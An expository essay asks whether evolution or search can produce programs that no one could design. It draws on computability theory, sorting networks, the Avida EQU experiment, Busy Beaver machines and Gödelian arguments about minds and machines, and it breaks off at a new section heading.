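# Can evolution produce software that no one could design?

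## What would it mean for a program to be beyond design?

A computer program is a finite sequence of instructions that a machine carries out. People write most programs, each for a purpose they can state as a specification. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, exact enough for someone to judge whether a given program does it. "Put any four numbers into ascending order" is a specification. A mathematical function is a rule that pairs each input with one output. A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input, whether or not anyone knows that program.

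Programs can also arise without anyone writing them. Evolution combines variation and selection: things are copied with small differences, and some leave more copies than others. This doesn't require living tissue. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran the process on short self-copying programs inside a computer. They cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the view that evolution happens wherever replication, variation and competition occur together. An engineer who wants a particular result adds a fitness function, a measure that determines which candidates the search keeps. Training a neural network is similar, because an optimisation process sets the numerical weights instead of a programmer.

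Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, compared conventional and evolutionary design of electronic circuits. Conventional engineers work from the top down, from an abstract specification to a physical device, and by 2005 they could build a chip with a hundred million transistors and control every one. Evolutionary design generates and tests candidate circuits. Sekanina reported that it can produce a circuit that meets its specification even though, in general, nobody understands how or why the circuit performs the computation. He also noted that setting up the evolutionary process may be harder than designing the circuit directly.

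There are programs that no one designed, but it is harder to say whether there are any that no one could design, mainly because it is unclear what "could" means here.

### Two theorems about all programs at once

Computability theory has famous proofs that certain things cannot be done, and it is tempting to look for the answer there.

The best-known limit concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved, in a paper published in 1937, that no single method does this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could always return the right answer, given the text of any program and an input. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H returns yes, D loops forever. If H returns no, D stops. Now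 suppose D is run on its own text. If D halts, H must have returned no, which was wrong. If D loops, H must have returned yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do (as opposed to how their text looks) that some programs have and others lack. No single method can decide any such property for all programs. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program computes squares. To learn whether some program A halts on input i, one could write a new program that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of the number its user supplied. The new program computes squares exactly when A halts on i, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

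Rice's theorem rules out a universal tool that takes any program and any specification and reports whether they match. Like the halting theorem, it concerns a single method for all programs and does not identify a particular program that nobody can understand. For any single program and input, one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer to the halting question, even if nobody knows which. Programmers routinely settle the question for individual programs. For example, a program that performs five steps in a row and has no loops halts. Designers only have to judge the programs they choose to write, so they can keep to restricted forms of programming in which checking is possible, or require every program to come with a proof of its correctness.

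Evolution does not avoid the limits of Rice's theorem either. A fitness function scores a program on a finite number of runs, and the program can pass all of them and fail on the next.

### Why some procedure prints every program

No program is beyond design in the strongest sense, which is that no procedure other than evolution could produce it. A program is a finite text, and any finite text can be produced by an instruction to print it. A person with a copy of the program could follow that instruction by typing it out.

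A sceptic may object that this argument assumes we already have the finished program, but it can be made without that assumption. Someone could list all texts of one character, then all texts of two characters, and so on, alphabetically within each length. The list would eventually include every program that evolution has produced or ever will.

The list of all possible program texts doesn't show which one is right. It also gets long very quickly. Lenski and colleagues used a language of 26 instructions, and one of their evolved programs was 60 instructions long; there are about 10^85 texts of that length. The finite-text argument therefore refutes the claim that no procedure could produce the program, but a designer might still not recognise the right text or be able to complete the search for it.

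A usable definition has to take those worries into account. The phrase "intentionally irreducible" has no established meaning in computer science, but it can describe a program that a given designer cannot reach from a specification by justified steps, and can get only by testing candidates or by copying. A step is justified if the designer has a reason to take it before seeing how the result performs. "Intentionally" here means that intention is not enough to arrive at the program, not that somebody made it irreducible on purpose. The similarly named "irreducibility principle" of Samuelis, in *Notes on the Emerging Science of Software Evolution*, is the different thesis that the design of application software cannot be deduced from concepts at a lower level of abstraction. It concerns levels of description and applies to software that people write in the ordinary way.

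The definition depends on the designer, the specification, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. The designer matters because a step that a specialist can justify may be a guess for a beginner. The specification matters because sorting thirteen numbers with at most 45 comparisons takes far more ingenuity than just sorting them. The budget matters because a designer with unlimited patience could check every candidate and call that a proof by cases. There is no sharp boundary between deriving a program and testing candidates, and the budget helps set where it falls.

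### Sorting four numbers, twice

A sorting network, for example, is a fixed list of comparisons. Four numbers sit on four wires, and the comparator (1,2) compares the values on wires 1 and 2 and swaps them if necessary, so that the smaller ends up on the lower-numbered wire. The specification is that the numbers end up in ascending order, whatever the input.

Here is a derivation. Apply (1,2) and (3,4), so that each pair is in order. The smallest of the four numbers must be the smaller member of its own pair, so it is now on wire 1 or wire 3, and (1,3) brings it to wire 1. By the same reasoning the largest is on wire 2 or wire 4, and (2,4) brings it to wire 4. The two middle values are on wires 2 and 3 in an unknown order, and (2,3) settles it. That makes five comparators:

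(1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3)

Reasoning also shows that four comparators would not be enough. Four numbers can arrive in 24 orders. Each comparator either swaps or does not, so four comparators allow at most 16 patterns of swaps. Two different orders that undergo the same pattern cannot both come out sorted.

A search can find a sorting network without that argument. Four wires allow six different comparators, so there are 6^5 = 7,776 lists of five. A list that sorts all 16 arrangements of zeros and ones sorts every input. This is because a network that ever leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller one also fails when every number up to the smaller one is replaced with 0 and every number above it with 1. Exactly 12 of the 7,776 lists pass, so a random draw succeeds about once in 648 tries. The 12 lists are three different networks, each written in four equivalent orders.

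Variation and selection do better than blind drawing. Let the fitness function be the number of the 16 test inputs that come out sorted, and suppose the starting list is

(1,2), (3,4), (1,4), (2,4), (1,4)

which scores 9. A random change turns the last comparator into (2,3), the score rises to 14, and selection keeps the change. Another random change turns the third comparator into (1,3), and the score is 16. (A real run would include many failed changes between these two, and it might get stuck for a while.) The result is the network from the derivation, comparator for comparator. Yet nothing in the run corresponds to the thought that the smallest number must be the smaller member of its pair.

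A program is not intentionally irreducible just because it evolved; this one has a derivation that fits in a paragraph. The searcher also knows that the program is correct, because passing all 16 tests is as good a proof as the derivation. But the searcher had no reason to choose that list before testing it.

Recipes exist that produce a correct sorting network for any number of inputs, so people can design one that sorts thirteen numbers. The smallest known network for thirteen has 45 comparators. Hugues Juillé found it in 1995 by simulated genetic breeding, a method similar to one the computer scientist Danny Hillis had used some years before. Nobody has yet proved whether 43 or 44 comparators would be enough. Whether Juillé's network is beyond design depends on whether the specification includes the limit of 45 comparators or only requires correct sorting.

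### Five claims under one phrase

Calling a program "beyond design" could mean at least five things, even after we set aside the claim that no procedure could print it. Each of these five claims needs its own kind of evidence.

1. No one can knowingly produce the program. Somebody might type it by luck or print it in the course of a long list, but no designer could pick it out as the one wanted. In short, it is not constructible. A single designer who has the program and good grounds for believing it correct refutes the claim.

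2. No one can derive it from its specification. This is a weaker claim. A person who found the four-input network by search and checked it on all 16 inputs produced it knowingly, with no derivation. The field of program synthesis, the automatic production of programs from specifications, is largely an attempt to show that derivations are available and that machines can find them.

3. Only evolution can reach it. This compares methods, so it needs evidence about the alternatives and not just an evolutionary success. Plain enumeration reaches everything eventually, which means that the claim is empty until someone states a budget.

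4. No one can have it without spending the computation that evolution spent. Here the question is whether a shortcut exists. The claim is related to computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome cannot be found substantially faster than by running it.

5. No one can explain it afterwards. This concerns reverse engineering, the work of finding out from a finished system how its parts produce its behaviour.

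These are easy to confuse. Sekanina's remark that people generally do not understand how evolved circuits compute is about explanation, though it can sound like a remark about derivation. Someone might have been able to design a version of a circuit that nobody can explain. The converse inference also fails, since the search found the four-input network without any insight, and anyone can explain it.

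The definition of "intentionally irreducible" is closest to the claim about derivation, but its budget also brings in the claim about computation. The definition leaves open whether someone could explain the program later. If a later explanation gives a chain of reasons from the specification to the program, then the program was derivable all along, and the designer only lacked the knowledge to derive it.

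### This program, or any program that does the job

Each of the five claims can also be read in two ways, as a claim about this exact program, instruction for instruction, or about any program that does the same job.

The experiment by Lenski and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Programs that evolved the ability to perform logic operations on their inputs received extra processing time. The largest reward was for EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at every position where they agree. The language had only one logical instruction, "nand", and EQU requires at least five uses of it, along with other instructions to move the data around. EQU evolved in 23 of 50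 populations under the same conditions.

In the population that the experimenters traced most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and stood 111 mutational steps from the ancestor. No sane designer would write that text. Nothing in the specification favours it over the enormous number of other texts that would serve, and parts of it are there because of accidents along the way. But the experimenters also wrote a program for EQU by hand, and theirs needed 19 instructions. (It did not copy itself, which the evolved one did, so the comparison covers only the EQU part of the job.)

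The claim that no one could derive an evolved program from its specification can refer to that exact program or to any program that does the same job. The first version is true of nearly all software, including software that people write, because no specification determines the names of variables or the order of steps that can be swapped. It therefore shows almost nothing about evolution. The second version is the one worth testing, both for derivation and for the question of what only evolution can reach, and it is false for EQU.

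Explanation is the exception, because someone who relies on a particular evolved program wants to know how that program works. A tidier program helps them only if it can replace the evolved one, and that depends on what "the same job" includes. Two programs that agree on every output may still differ in speed, memory use, or behavior on faulty hardware. If the job is described in enough detail, only one program can do it, and the two versions of the claim become the same.

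### Irreducible complexity is a different claim

In 1996 the biochemist Michael Behe used a similar-sounding phrase, "irreducibly complex", for nearly the opposite idea. He applied it to a system of several interacting parts that contribute to a basic function, where removing any one part makes the system stop working. He argued that such a system could not arise directly by small successive changes, because any precursor that lacked a part would not have functioned, and selection can act only on things that already work. Advocates of intelligent design wanted to conclude that such systems need a designer. An intentionally irreducible system would be one that evolution can reach but designers cannot.

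Behe's argument is flawed because it treats evolution as if it could only add parts, when evolution can also alter and remove them. The geneticist Muller (1918) had in effect pointed this out 78 years earlier, in *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids*. In a passage reproduced by the TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, Muller described how features that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary" because other features had changed so as to depend on them. He expected evolved organisms to be full of parts whose loss is fatal. The TalkOrigins Archive reduces the reply to two steps, adding a part and then making it necessary, and illustrates them with a bridge of three stones in a row. A flat slab laid across the top is unnecessary at first, but once the middle stone is taken away, the slab holds up the crossing and no remaining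 stone can be removed. The bridge is passable at every stage.

Parts can also change their use during evolution, which is called exaptation. McShea and Hordijk, summarising the dispute in *Evolutionary Biology*, note that modern Darwinians add this possibility to the older reply that the intermediates were useful in themselves.

Graham, Christensen and Oppacher, in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm for Reducible Complexity*, tested directly for irreducible complexity using a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions. The population was 50, and each individual was a pattern of four types of box on a board of 30 rows and 14 columns. A virtual ball passed through the board, and the boxes redirected it, copied it and changed the points it carried. Fitness was the points collected minus a penalty, which the program adjusted over time to make the game harder. An individual with a fitness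 of zero or less could not become a parent. An individual counted as irreducibly complex if it had at least five boxes and removing any one of them made it inviable.

Over 600 runs of 5,000 generations each, the average share of viable individuals that passed this test began at zero, reached about 90 per cent by generation 1,000 and then rose slowly towards 100. Some of the systems had more than a hundred parts, all of them critical. *Irreducible complexity in a genetic algorithm*, a companion paper by Graham, Oppacher and Christensen (2007), attributes the result to a changing fitness function and a pressure towards economy. The likely mechanism is Muller's, with the environment supplying the second step. A box that earned a few spare points when the game was easy becomes necessary for survival when the game is hard. A critic could object that "function" here means only staying above zero.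 Graham and colleagues chose this definition openly, because loose definitions of "system", "function" and "part" allow the criteria to shift during the argument.

The Avida programs show the same pattern with a more complex function. When Lenski and colleagues disabled the instructions of the first EQU program one at a time, they found that 35 of the 60 were essential to EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler operations that the program performed, which means much of the code for EQU was useful before EQU existed. EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier, which had destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

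The Panda's Thumb post *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004) quotes Behe's complaint to the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that there was "precious little real biology in this project" and that genetic sequences would have been more persuasive than made-up computer programs. This complaint has some force against using Avida to draw conclusions about bacteria, but none when the question is about software, because the programs are then the subject of study.

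Whether a program needs every part also has little to do with whether it is beyond design. The four-input sorting network has five comparators, and removing any one breaks it because no network of four can sort four inputs. It passes the test that Graham and colleagues used, yet a student can derive it in a few minutes. By contrast, Lenski and colleagues found an evolved program that seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in their own handwritten program. It turned out to be partly redundant, so disabling one instruction at a time had not revealed every instruction that took part. Redundancy helps such a program survive the loss of an instruction more easily, but it also makes it harder to work out what each instruction does.

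## Can a program exist that no one could knowingly produce?

The strongest of the five claims is that there is a program no one can knowingly produce. Mathematicians have long been able to prove that a program exists without identifying it. The simplest such proof concerns the digits of π.

### Sevens in the digits of π

Let h(n) be 1 if n sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π, and 0 if they do not. The obvious program searches through the digits and prints 1 when it finds the run. If there is no run, the search never ends, so the program never prints 0.

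Still, h is computable. If π contains runs of sevens of every length, then "print 1" gives the right answer for every n. Otherwise there is a longest run, of some length k, and the right program is "print 1 if n is at most k, and 0 otherwise". Anyone can write programs like these, and one of them computes h, but nobody knows which one.

Zach (2005), in *Intuitionists need new examples*, pointed out that ten sevens in a row begin at digit 22,869,046,249 of π, so h(n) is 1 for every n up to 10. Intuitionists are mathematicians who accept a proof that something exists only if it shows how to construct the thing. Two of them, Brouwer and Heyting, had used whether 0123456789 occurs in π as an example of an open problem, but the sequence is now known to begin at digit 17,387,594,880. Most mathematicians accept the argument that h is computable, but an intuitionist would reject it because it relies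 on one of two cases being true without settling which.

"Print 1" is probably the right program. AskPhilosophers, a website that answers readers' questions, explains that if the digits of π came from rolls of a fair ten-sided die, a run of a thousand sevens, or of any other number of sevens, would eventually turn up with probability 1. But the digits don't come from a die, so this is not a proof, and someone who types "print 1" lacks a way to show that the program is right.

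For some functions, a given set of axioms can never prove which program is correct. Let T be a system of axioms for mathematics, and let f(n) be 1 for every n if T is consistent and 0 for every n if it is not. T proves that f is computable, because either "print 1" or "print 0" computes it. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. So if T is consistent, "print 1" is the right program, but T cannot prove that it is.

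### Tests that nobody can write down

The function f is artificial, but similar gaps occur in ordinary mathematics. Elwyn Berlekamp, John Conway and Richard Guy described one in their 1982 book *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays*. In the game of Sylver Coinage, two players take turns naming positive whole numbers. No one may name a number that is a sum of numbers already named (repeats allowed), and whoever has to name 1 loses. Opening with a prime number of 5 or more wins. Opening with a larger multiple of such a prime loses, because the opponent can name the prime and reach the same position as if they had opened with it. Only finitely many of the remaining numbers, those with no prime factors except 2 and 3, are winning openings. A program containing these rules and a list of those finitely many numbers would judge every opening correctly, but nobody knows the list.

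A much larger family of examples comes from graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. Dinneen calls a graph H a minor of a graph G if contracting lines in some part of G produces H, where contracting a line means shrinking it until its two ends merge. Some properties pass from a graph to all its minors. One is planarity, which means that the graph can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. The complete list of obstacles to planarity consists of two small graphs, and a graph is planar exactly when it has neither as a minor.

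Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in a series of twenty papers, that every property of this kind has a finite list of forbidden minors. Checking a graph for each forbidden minor in turn is therefore a fast test for the property. The number of checks is fixed, and each takes time that grows no faster than the cube of the number of points. But the proof does not show how to find the list.

In the late 1980s Michael Fellows and Michael Langston used the theorem to prove that polynomial-time tests exist for a number of problems whose difficulty nobody had been able to determine. The running time of such a test grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. One of the problems is whether a graph can be placed in three-dimensional space so that no two of its loops are linked like those of a chain. There are infinitely many ways to place a graph in space, so it was unclear whether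 even a slow test existed, but the theorem guarantees a fast one. Fellows and Langston also noted that even someone who had the test would learn only whether a suitable arrangement exists, and might still have no way to construct it.

Mathematicians later closed some of these gaps. In the 1990s, Robertson, Seymour and Robin Thomas found the list for linked loops, which has seven graphs. Cattell and Fellows (2000) treated computing such lists as a task for finite automata and automatic theorem-proving. However, even a program that recognises a property does not, in general, provide enough information to compute its list of forbidden graphs.

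Fellows and Langston also found a way to do without the complete list. It applies when solutions are easy to check, a slow test is known, and a fast yes-or-no test could guide the construction of a solution. The program keeps a partial list of forbidden graphs. If the input contains one of them, the answer is no. Otherwise the program treats the partial list as complete and uses it to construct a solution piece by piece. If the solution passes the check, the answer is yes. If it fails, the list must be missing a forbidden graph, so the program uses the slow test to find one, adds it and tries again. The full list is finite, so the number of retries has a limit that holds for every input. People can write this program and prove that it is correct and runs in polynomial time, but they may be unable to calculate how long it will take.

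### Running every program at once

That program gets around missing knowledge by searching for it while it runs. Leonid Levin had described a much more general search in 1973. It applies to any problem where a proposed answer is easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. The search goes in rounds:

1. In round i, take every program that is at most i bits long.
2. Run each program of length l for 2^(i − l) steps, so that an extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time.
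3. Check anything the programs print, and stop if it is a correct answer.
4. If nothing passes, go to the next round, in which every program gets twice as long.

The running time is easy to work out. Suppose no program is the beginning of another. Then the shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. If some program of length l can find and check an answer in t steps, it will succeed by the first round in which 2^(i − l) is at least t. All the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps in total.

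Levin's search is therefore slower than any given program for the problem by a factor of about 2 to the power of that program's length, and this factor stays the same however large the problem gets. For factoring, this means Levin's search is already as fast as any possible method, up to a constant factor, although nobody knows how fast that is. If there is a very fast factoring program that nobody has thought of, Levin's search runs it.

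The constant factor makes Levin's search impractical. The handwritten program for EQU in the Avida experiment had 19 instructions from a language of 26, so it is about 89 bits long and the factor is nearly 10^27. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need over twenty years for each step that the successful program took. For the evolved program of 60 instructions, the factor is about 10^85. Levin's search also does not make use of partial success, and it needs a way to check answers. It cannot help with h, because nobody can check a claim that π contains no run of a thousand sevens.

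(The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile, applies a similar search to proofs.)

### Small machines that nobody designed

People have carried out exhaustive searches for much smaller programs. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, which concerns Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Turing used in his proof about halting. A machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and is always in one of n states. Its state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No program can compute S(n) for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine that runs for more than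 S(n) steps never halts. Some individual values are known, however, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give its complete instructions:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
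| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

1RB means "write 1, move right and go to state B".

Nobody planned how this machine would work, but people have since explained it. Every so often, the tape contains only an unbroken block of x ones. If x is divisible by 3, the next block has (5x + 18)/3 ones. If dividing x by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the next block has (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts soon afterwards. Starting from an empty tape, the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, and the last leaves a remainder of 2.

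Marxen and Buntrock's machine is the five-state champion, but nobody proved this for 35 years. Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) is 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation, and one known as mxdys assembled the final proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. The proof removes those that are copies of others or differ only in instructions they never use, and settles whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 halts. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on the field, the proof now also has a complete version in Lean, another proof checker. Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate all but two of the machines.

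To prove that a machine never halts, the collaborators usually looked for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. They wrote algorithms that found such sets for whole families of machines. The algorithms failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then settles into an infinite loop. Another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. Blanchard and colleagues call these machines "algorithms in the wild" and compare them to deep-sea life, because people found them only by exploring.

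Six-state machines are much harder. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the contributor who set a new lower limit on S(6) in June 2025 raised it again nine days later. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current limit as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. Here 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and a larger number after the arrows means a taller tower of exponents. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reported 797 undecided machines at the end of that month, counting equivalent ones once, and credited AI solvers with much of the month's progress. On 30 October 2026, 608 remained.

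Antihydra is one of the undecided machines. Whether it halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated probability of roughly 5 × 10^−224394395 that this happens, but nobody has proved that it never does. The rule resembles the Collatz problem, which is notoriously difficult.

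A compact description of a machine may therefore not settle whether it halts. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), describes an AI system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the Gemini model. The system found rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved the rules in Lean. The rules cover many steps at a time, but no one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

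Once machines have enough states, the usual axioms of mathematics are not sufficient to prove which one is the champion. There is a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of S(748). (The September issue of *TMBR* records an unverified claim of a 256-state machine of this type.) Some 748-state machine is still the champion, and a person could copy out its 748-row table by hand. But ZF cannot prove that it is the champion, because such a proof, combined with a count of the machine's steps, would give S(748).

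### Shortest programs

In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a limit of this kind for a natural specification, "the shortest program that prints this output". Every output that a program can print has at least one shortest program. But Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms can prove only finitely many programs to be shortest for their output.

Suppose a system proves only true statements. A program P lists the system's theorems one by one until it finds one of the form "Q is a shortest program for its output", where Q is longer than P. P then runs Q and prints its output. If the system had such a theorem, P would be a shorter program with the same output as Q, and the theorem would be false. So the system has no such theorem. The length of P is the length of a program that lists the system's theorems, plus a constant, and the system cannot prove that any program longer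 than P is a shortest program for its output.

A long enough search would show whether 45 comparators is the minimum for Juillé's sorting network, because there are only finitely many networks with 44 comparators, and each either sorts every input or fails on one. Checking all the programs shorter than Q doesn't work in the same way, because some of them never stop, and no general method distinguishes those from the ones that are merely slow. Even if evolution selected for short programs and found the shortest one, the fitness scores would not prove that it was the shortest.

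Stronger axioms raise the limit. In *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, Krajewski (1988) concluded that an ambitious machine needs to learn from its surroundings, as people do. Every true statement trivially has a proof in some system, because someone could add the statement as an axiom. The important question is whether people could have a good reason to accept that axiom.

### Gödel's disjunction

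In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel considered whether there are mathematical truths that people could never prove. He started from his incompleteness theorems, which apply to every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Such a system cannot prove every truth of arithmetic, and its own consistency is one of the truths it cannot prove. A later result makes it possible to restate the system's consistency as the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. Krajewski notes that the coefficients would be so large that nobody could hope to write the equation down.

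Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing’s machines*, reconstructed the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine could list all the axioms that are evident to the human mind.
2. Suppose also that people draw conclusions from them by mechanical rules. Everything that people can prove then forms a single formal system.
3. If this system is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.
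4. There is therefore a true statement about a polynomial equation that no human being can ever prove.

Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both.

Gödel believed that people could in principle solve every problem of this kind, so he favoured the first option. He then argued that the mind is more than the brain. Sieg points out that this argument needs three further assumptions: that there are no such unsolvable problems, that the brain is a finite machine, and that every finite machine is a Turing machine. All three are controversial.

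The philosopher Hao Wang reported a more cautious remark of Gödel's in his 1974 book *From Mathematics to Philosophy*. Gödel said that nothing proved so far rules out a theorem-proving machine that is in fact equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover such a machine empirically. But he said they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that all of its theorems about whole numbers were correct. Such a machine is probably the best candidate for a program that no one could knowingly produce. People could already be using it, and it could have agreed with mathematicians in every case so far, without anyone being able to prove that it was equivalent to mathematical intuition.

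### Benacerraf, Penrose and evolved minds

The philosopher John Lucas had made a stronger claim in 1961. He argued that for any machine proposed as a model of his mind, he could find a true statement that the machine could not prove, so he was not that machine. Krajewski replies that this begs the question. Lucas can see that the statement is true only if he knows the machine is consistent, and nothing guarantees that he can always know this.

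Paul Benacerraf asked in 1967 what survives of Lucas's argument. In simplified form, his answer was that three things cannot all be true of a mathematician:

- Some program M prints exactly the arithmetical statements that she can prove.
- She can prove that M does this.
- She can prove that everything she can prove is true.

If all three held, she could prove that M prints only truths and is therefore consistent. M would then print that it is consistent, because it prints everything she can prove. But a consistent M cannot prove its own consistency. One way out is to give up the second claim. She may then be a machine, but if so, she cannot prove which one.

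Natural selection might have given people a mathematical program too tangled for them to identify. The physicist Roger Penrose argued against this possibility in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He imagined robots that acquire mathematical ability through learning and selection. Nobody understands the finished robots, but their makers know the starting program, the learning rules and the simulated environment. A computer could in principle simulate every possible outcome of this process and collect all the statements that any robot would assert with complete confidence. These statements form a formal system. A robot that learned how it was made, and trusted the system, would conclude that the system was consistent and assert this with complete confidence. The system would then have to include the statement of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

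Penrose concluded that no process of this kind could produce robots with human mathematical understanding. He also doubted that natural selection could have given people a sound but unknowable program for advanced mathematics, because our ancestors gained nothing from proofs about infinite sets.

Penrose is right that an obscure program may come from a simple, well-understood process, and that anyone who knows the whole process can in principle compute the program. But his argument also requires knowing that everything the process produces is true, which is different from having a complete description of the process.

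### Replies to the Gödelian argument

All these arguments idealise mathematicians heavily. A real person proves only finitely many theorems, and a program could list them. To get an infinite system, we have to imagine a person with unlimited time and memory who never makes mistakes, and it's unclear which facts about actual people determine what this person would prove. Sieg raises a related problem for Gödel, who used "the human mind" to mean something more general than any individual's mind. It is hard to see why a mind in that sense should correspond to any particular brain.

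Another weakness is the premise that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this premise leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mathematician is a machine. If he is right, Penrose's robots contradict themselves because they are certain of their own soundness, and people with the same certainty would too. Gottlob Frege's work is also evidence against such certainty. He built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they were contradictory.

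Turing gave the most direct reply in a 1947 lecture, before any of these versions of the argument appeared. He said the theorems show that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes too, and he thought it unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. Gödel's theorems therefore do not rule out an evolved or trained program that usually gets mathematics right and revises its conclusions when it finds a contradiction.

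Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so he restricted his argument to statements they regard as unassailable. But Frege's axioms had seemed unassailable to Frege. A robot might likewise be right in nearly all its confident assertions and wrong in a few. The system formed from those assertions would then be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

Turing thought that mathematicians need judgement even when they have formal rules. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, he divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Beccuti (2024), in *Gödel and Turing on mathematical intuition*, explains that intuition, for Turing, means making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, while ingenuity means arranging the steps of a proof so that a mathematician can accept each one by intuition. Once the axioms and rules are fixed, a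 machine can list every proof, so patience can replace ingenuity. Intuition is harder to replace, and Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, notes that Turing admitted that going beyond a particular formal theory takes non-mechanical steps of intuition. Turing's view on this point was closer to Gödel's than people usually suppose.

### Having the right program without a proof

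In most of these cases, the obstacle is certifying that the program meets its specification, not writing it. Writing "Print 1" takes no skill, and Marxen and Buntrock found the five-state champion decades before anyone knew it was the champion.

The same obstacle applies to evolution. Suppose an experimenter bred five-state machines and rewarded those that ran longest before halting. The population might have reached the champion in 1989, but the experimenter would have known no more than Marxen and Buntrock did. For h, the experimenter could not even write a reliable fitness function, because scoring candidates on large n requires answers that nobody has. Evolution can produce a program that satisfies a specification no one can check, but only by luck.

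Whether anyone has "knowingly" produced such a program also depends on how much evidence knowledge requires. If strong evidence is enough, a person who writes "print 1" because of the argument about random digits may already have knowingly produced the program for h. If knowledge requires proof, much ordinary software fails the standard too. Neither standard favours evolution over design. Selection needs no proof to keep a program that works, and a designer who insists on proof will reject some of these programs, but designers can also accept programs that have only been tested.

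## Can a program be derived from a statement of what it should do?

Deriving a program means rewriting its specification, one justified step at a time, until a machine can run the result. In the 1970s Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger built a system called DEDALUS that did this automatically. As they explained in *Synthesis* (1979), its specifications expressed the purpose of a program without any hint of the algorithm. Some of the system's rules contained knowledge about a subject, such as numbers or lists, and a few were basic principles of programming.

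The greatest common divisor is an example of how such rules work. The specification is that the program, given two whole numbers x and y that are not both 0, must return the largest number that divides both.

1. If x is 0, every number divides it, so the answer is the largest divisor of y, which is y itself.
2. If x is not 0, let r be the remainder when y is divided by x. Since r is y minus a multiple of x, any number that divides x and y also divides r. Likewise, any number that divides r and x also divides y.
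3. The remaining task is to find the largest number that divides both r and x. This is the original task with different numbers, so the program can call itself.
4. Since r is smaller than x, the first number shrinks with every call and must reach 0.

For 18 and 48, the pairs are (18, 48), (12, 18), (6, 12) and (0, 6), and the answer is 6. This is Euclid's algorithm. DEDALUS had a rule for splitting a task into cases, as in the first two steps, and another for recognising that a subtask repeats the original task, as in the third.

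Remainders don't appear in the specification, so a person or a search has to introduce them. Derivation therefore involves trial and error too, but every step tried is known to be valid, so any program it produces is correct.

### Church's problem

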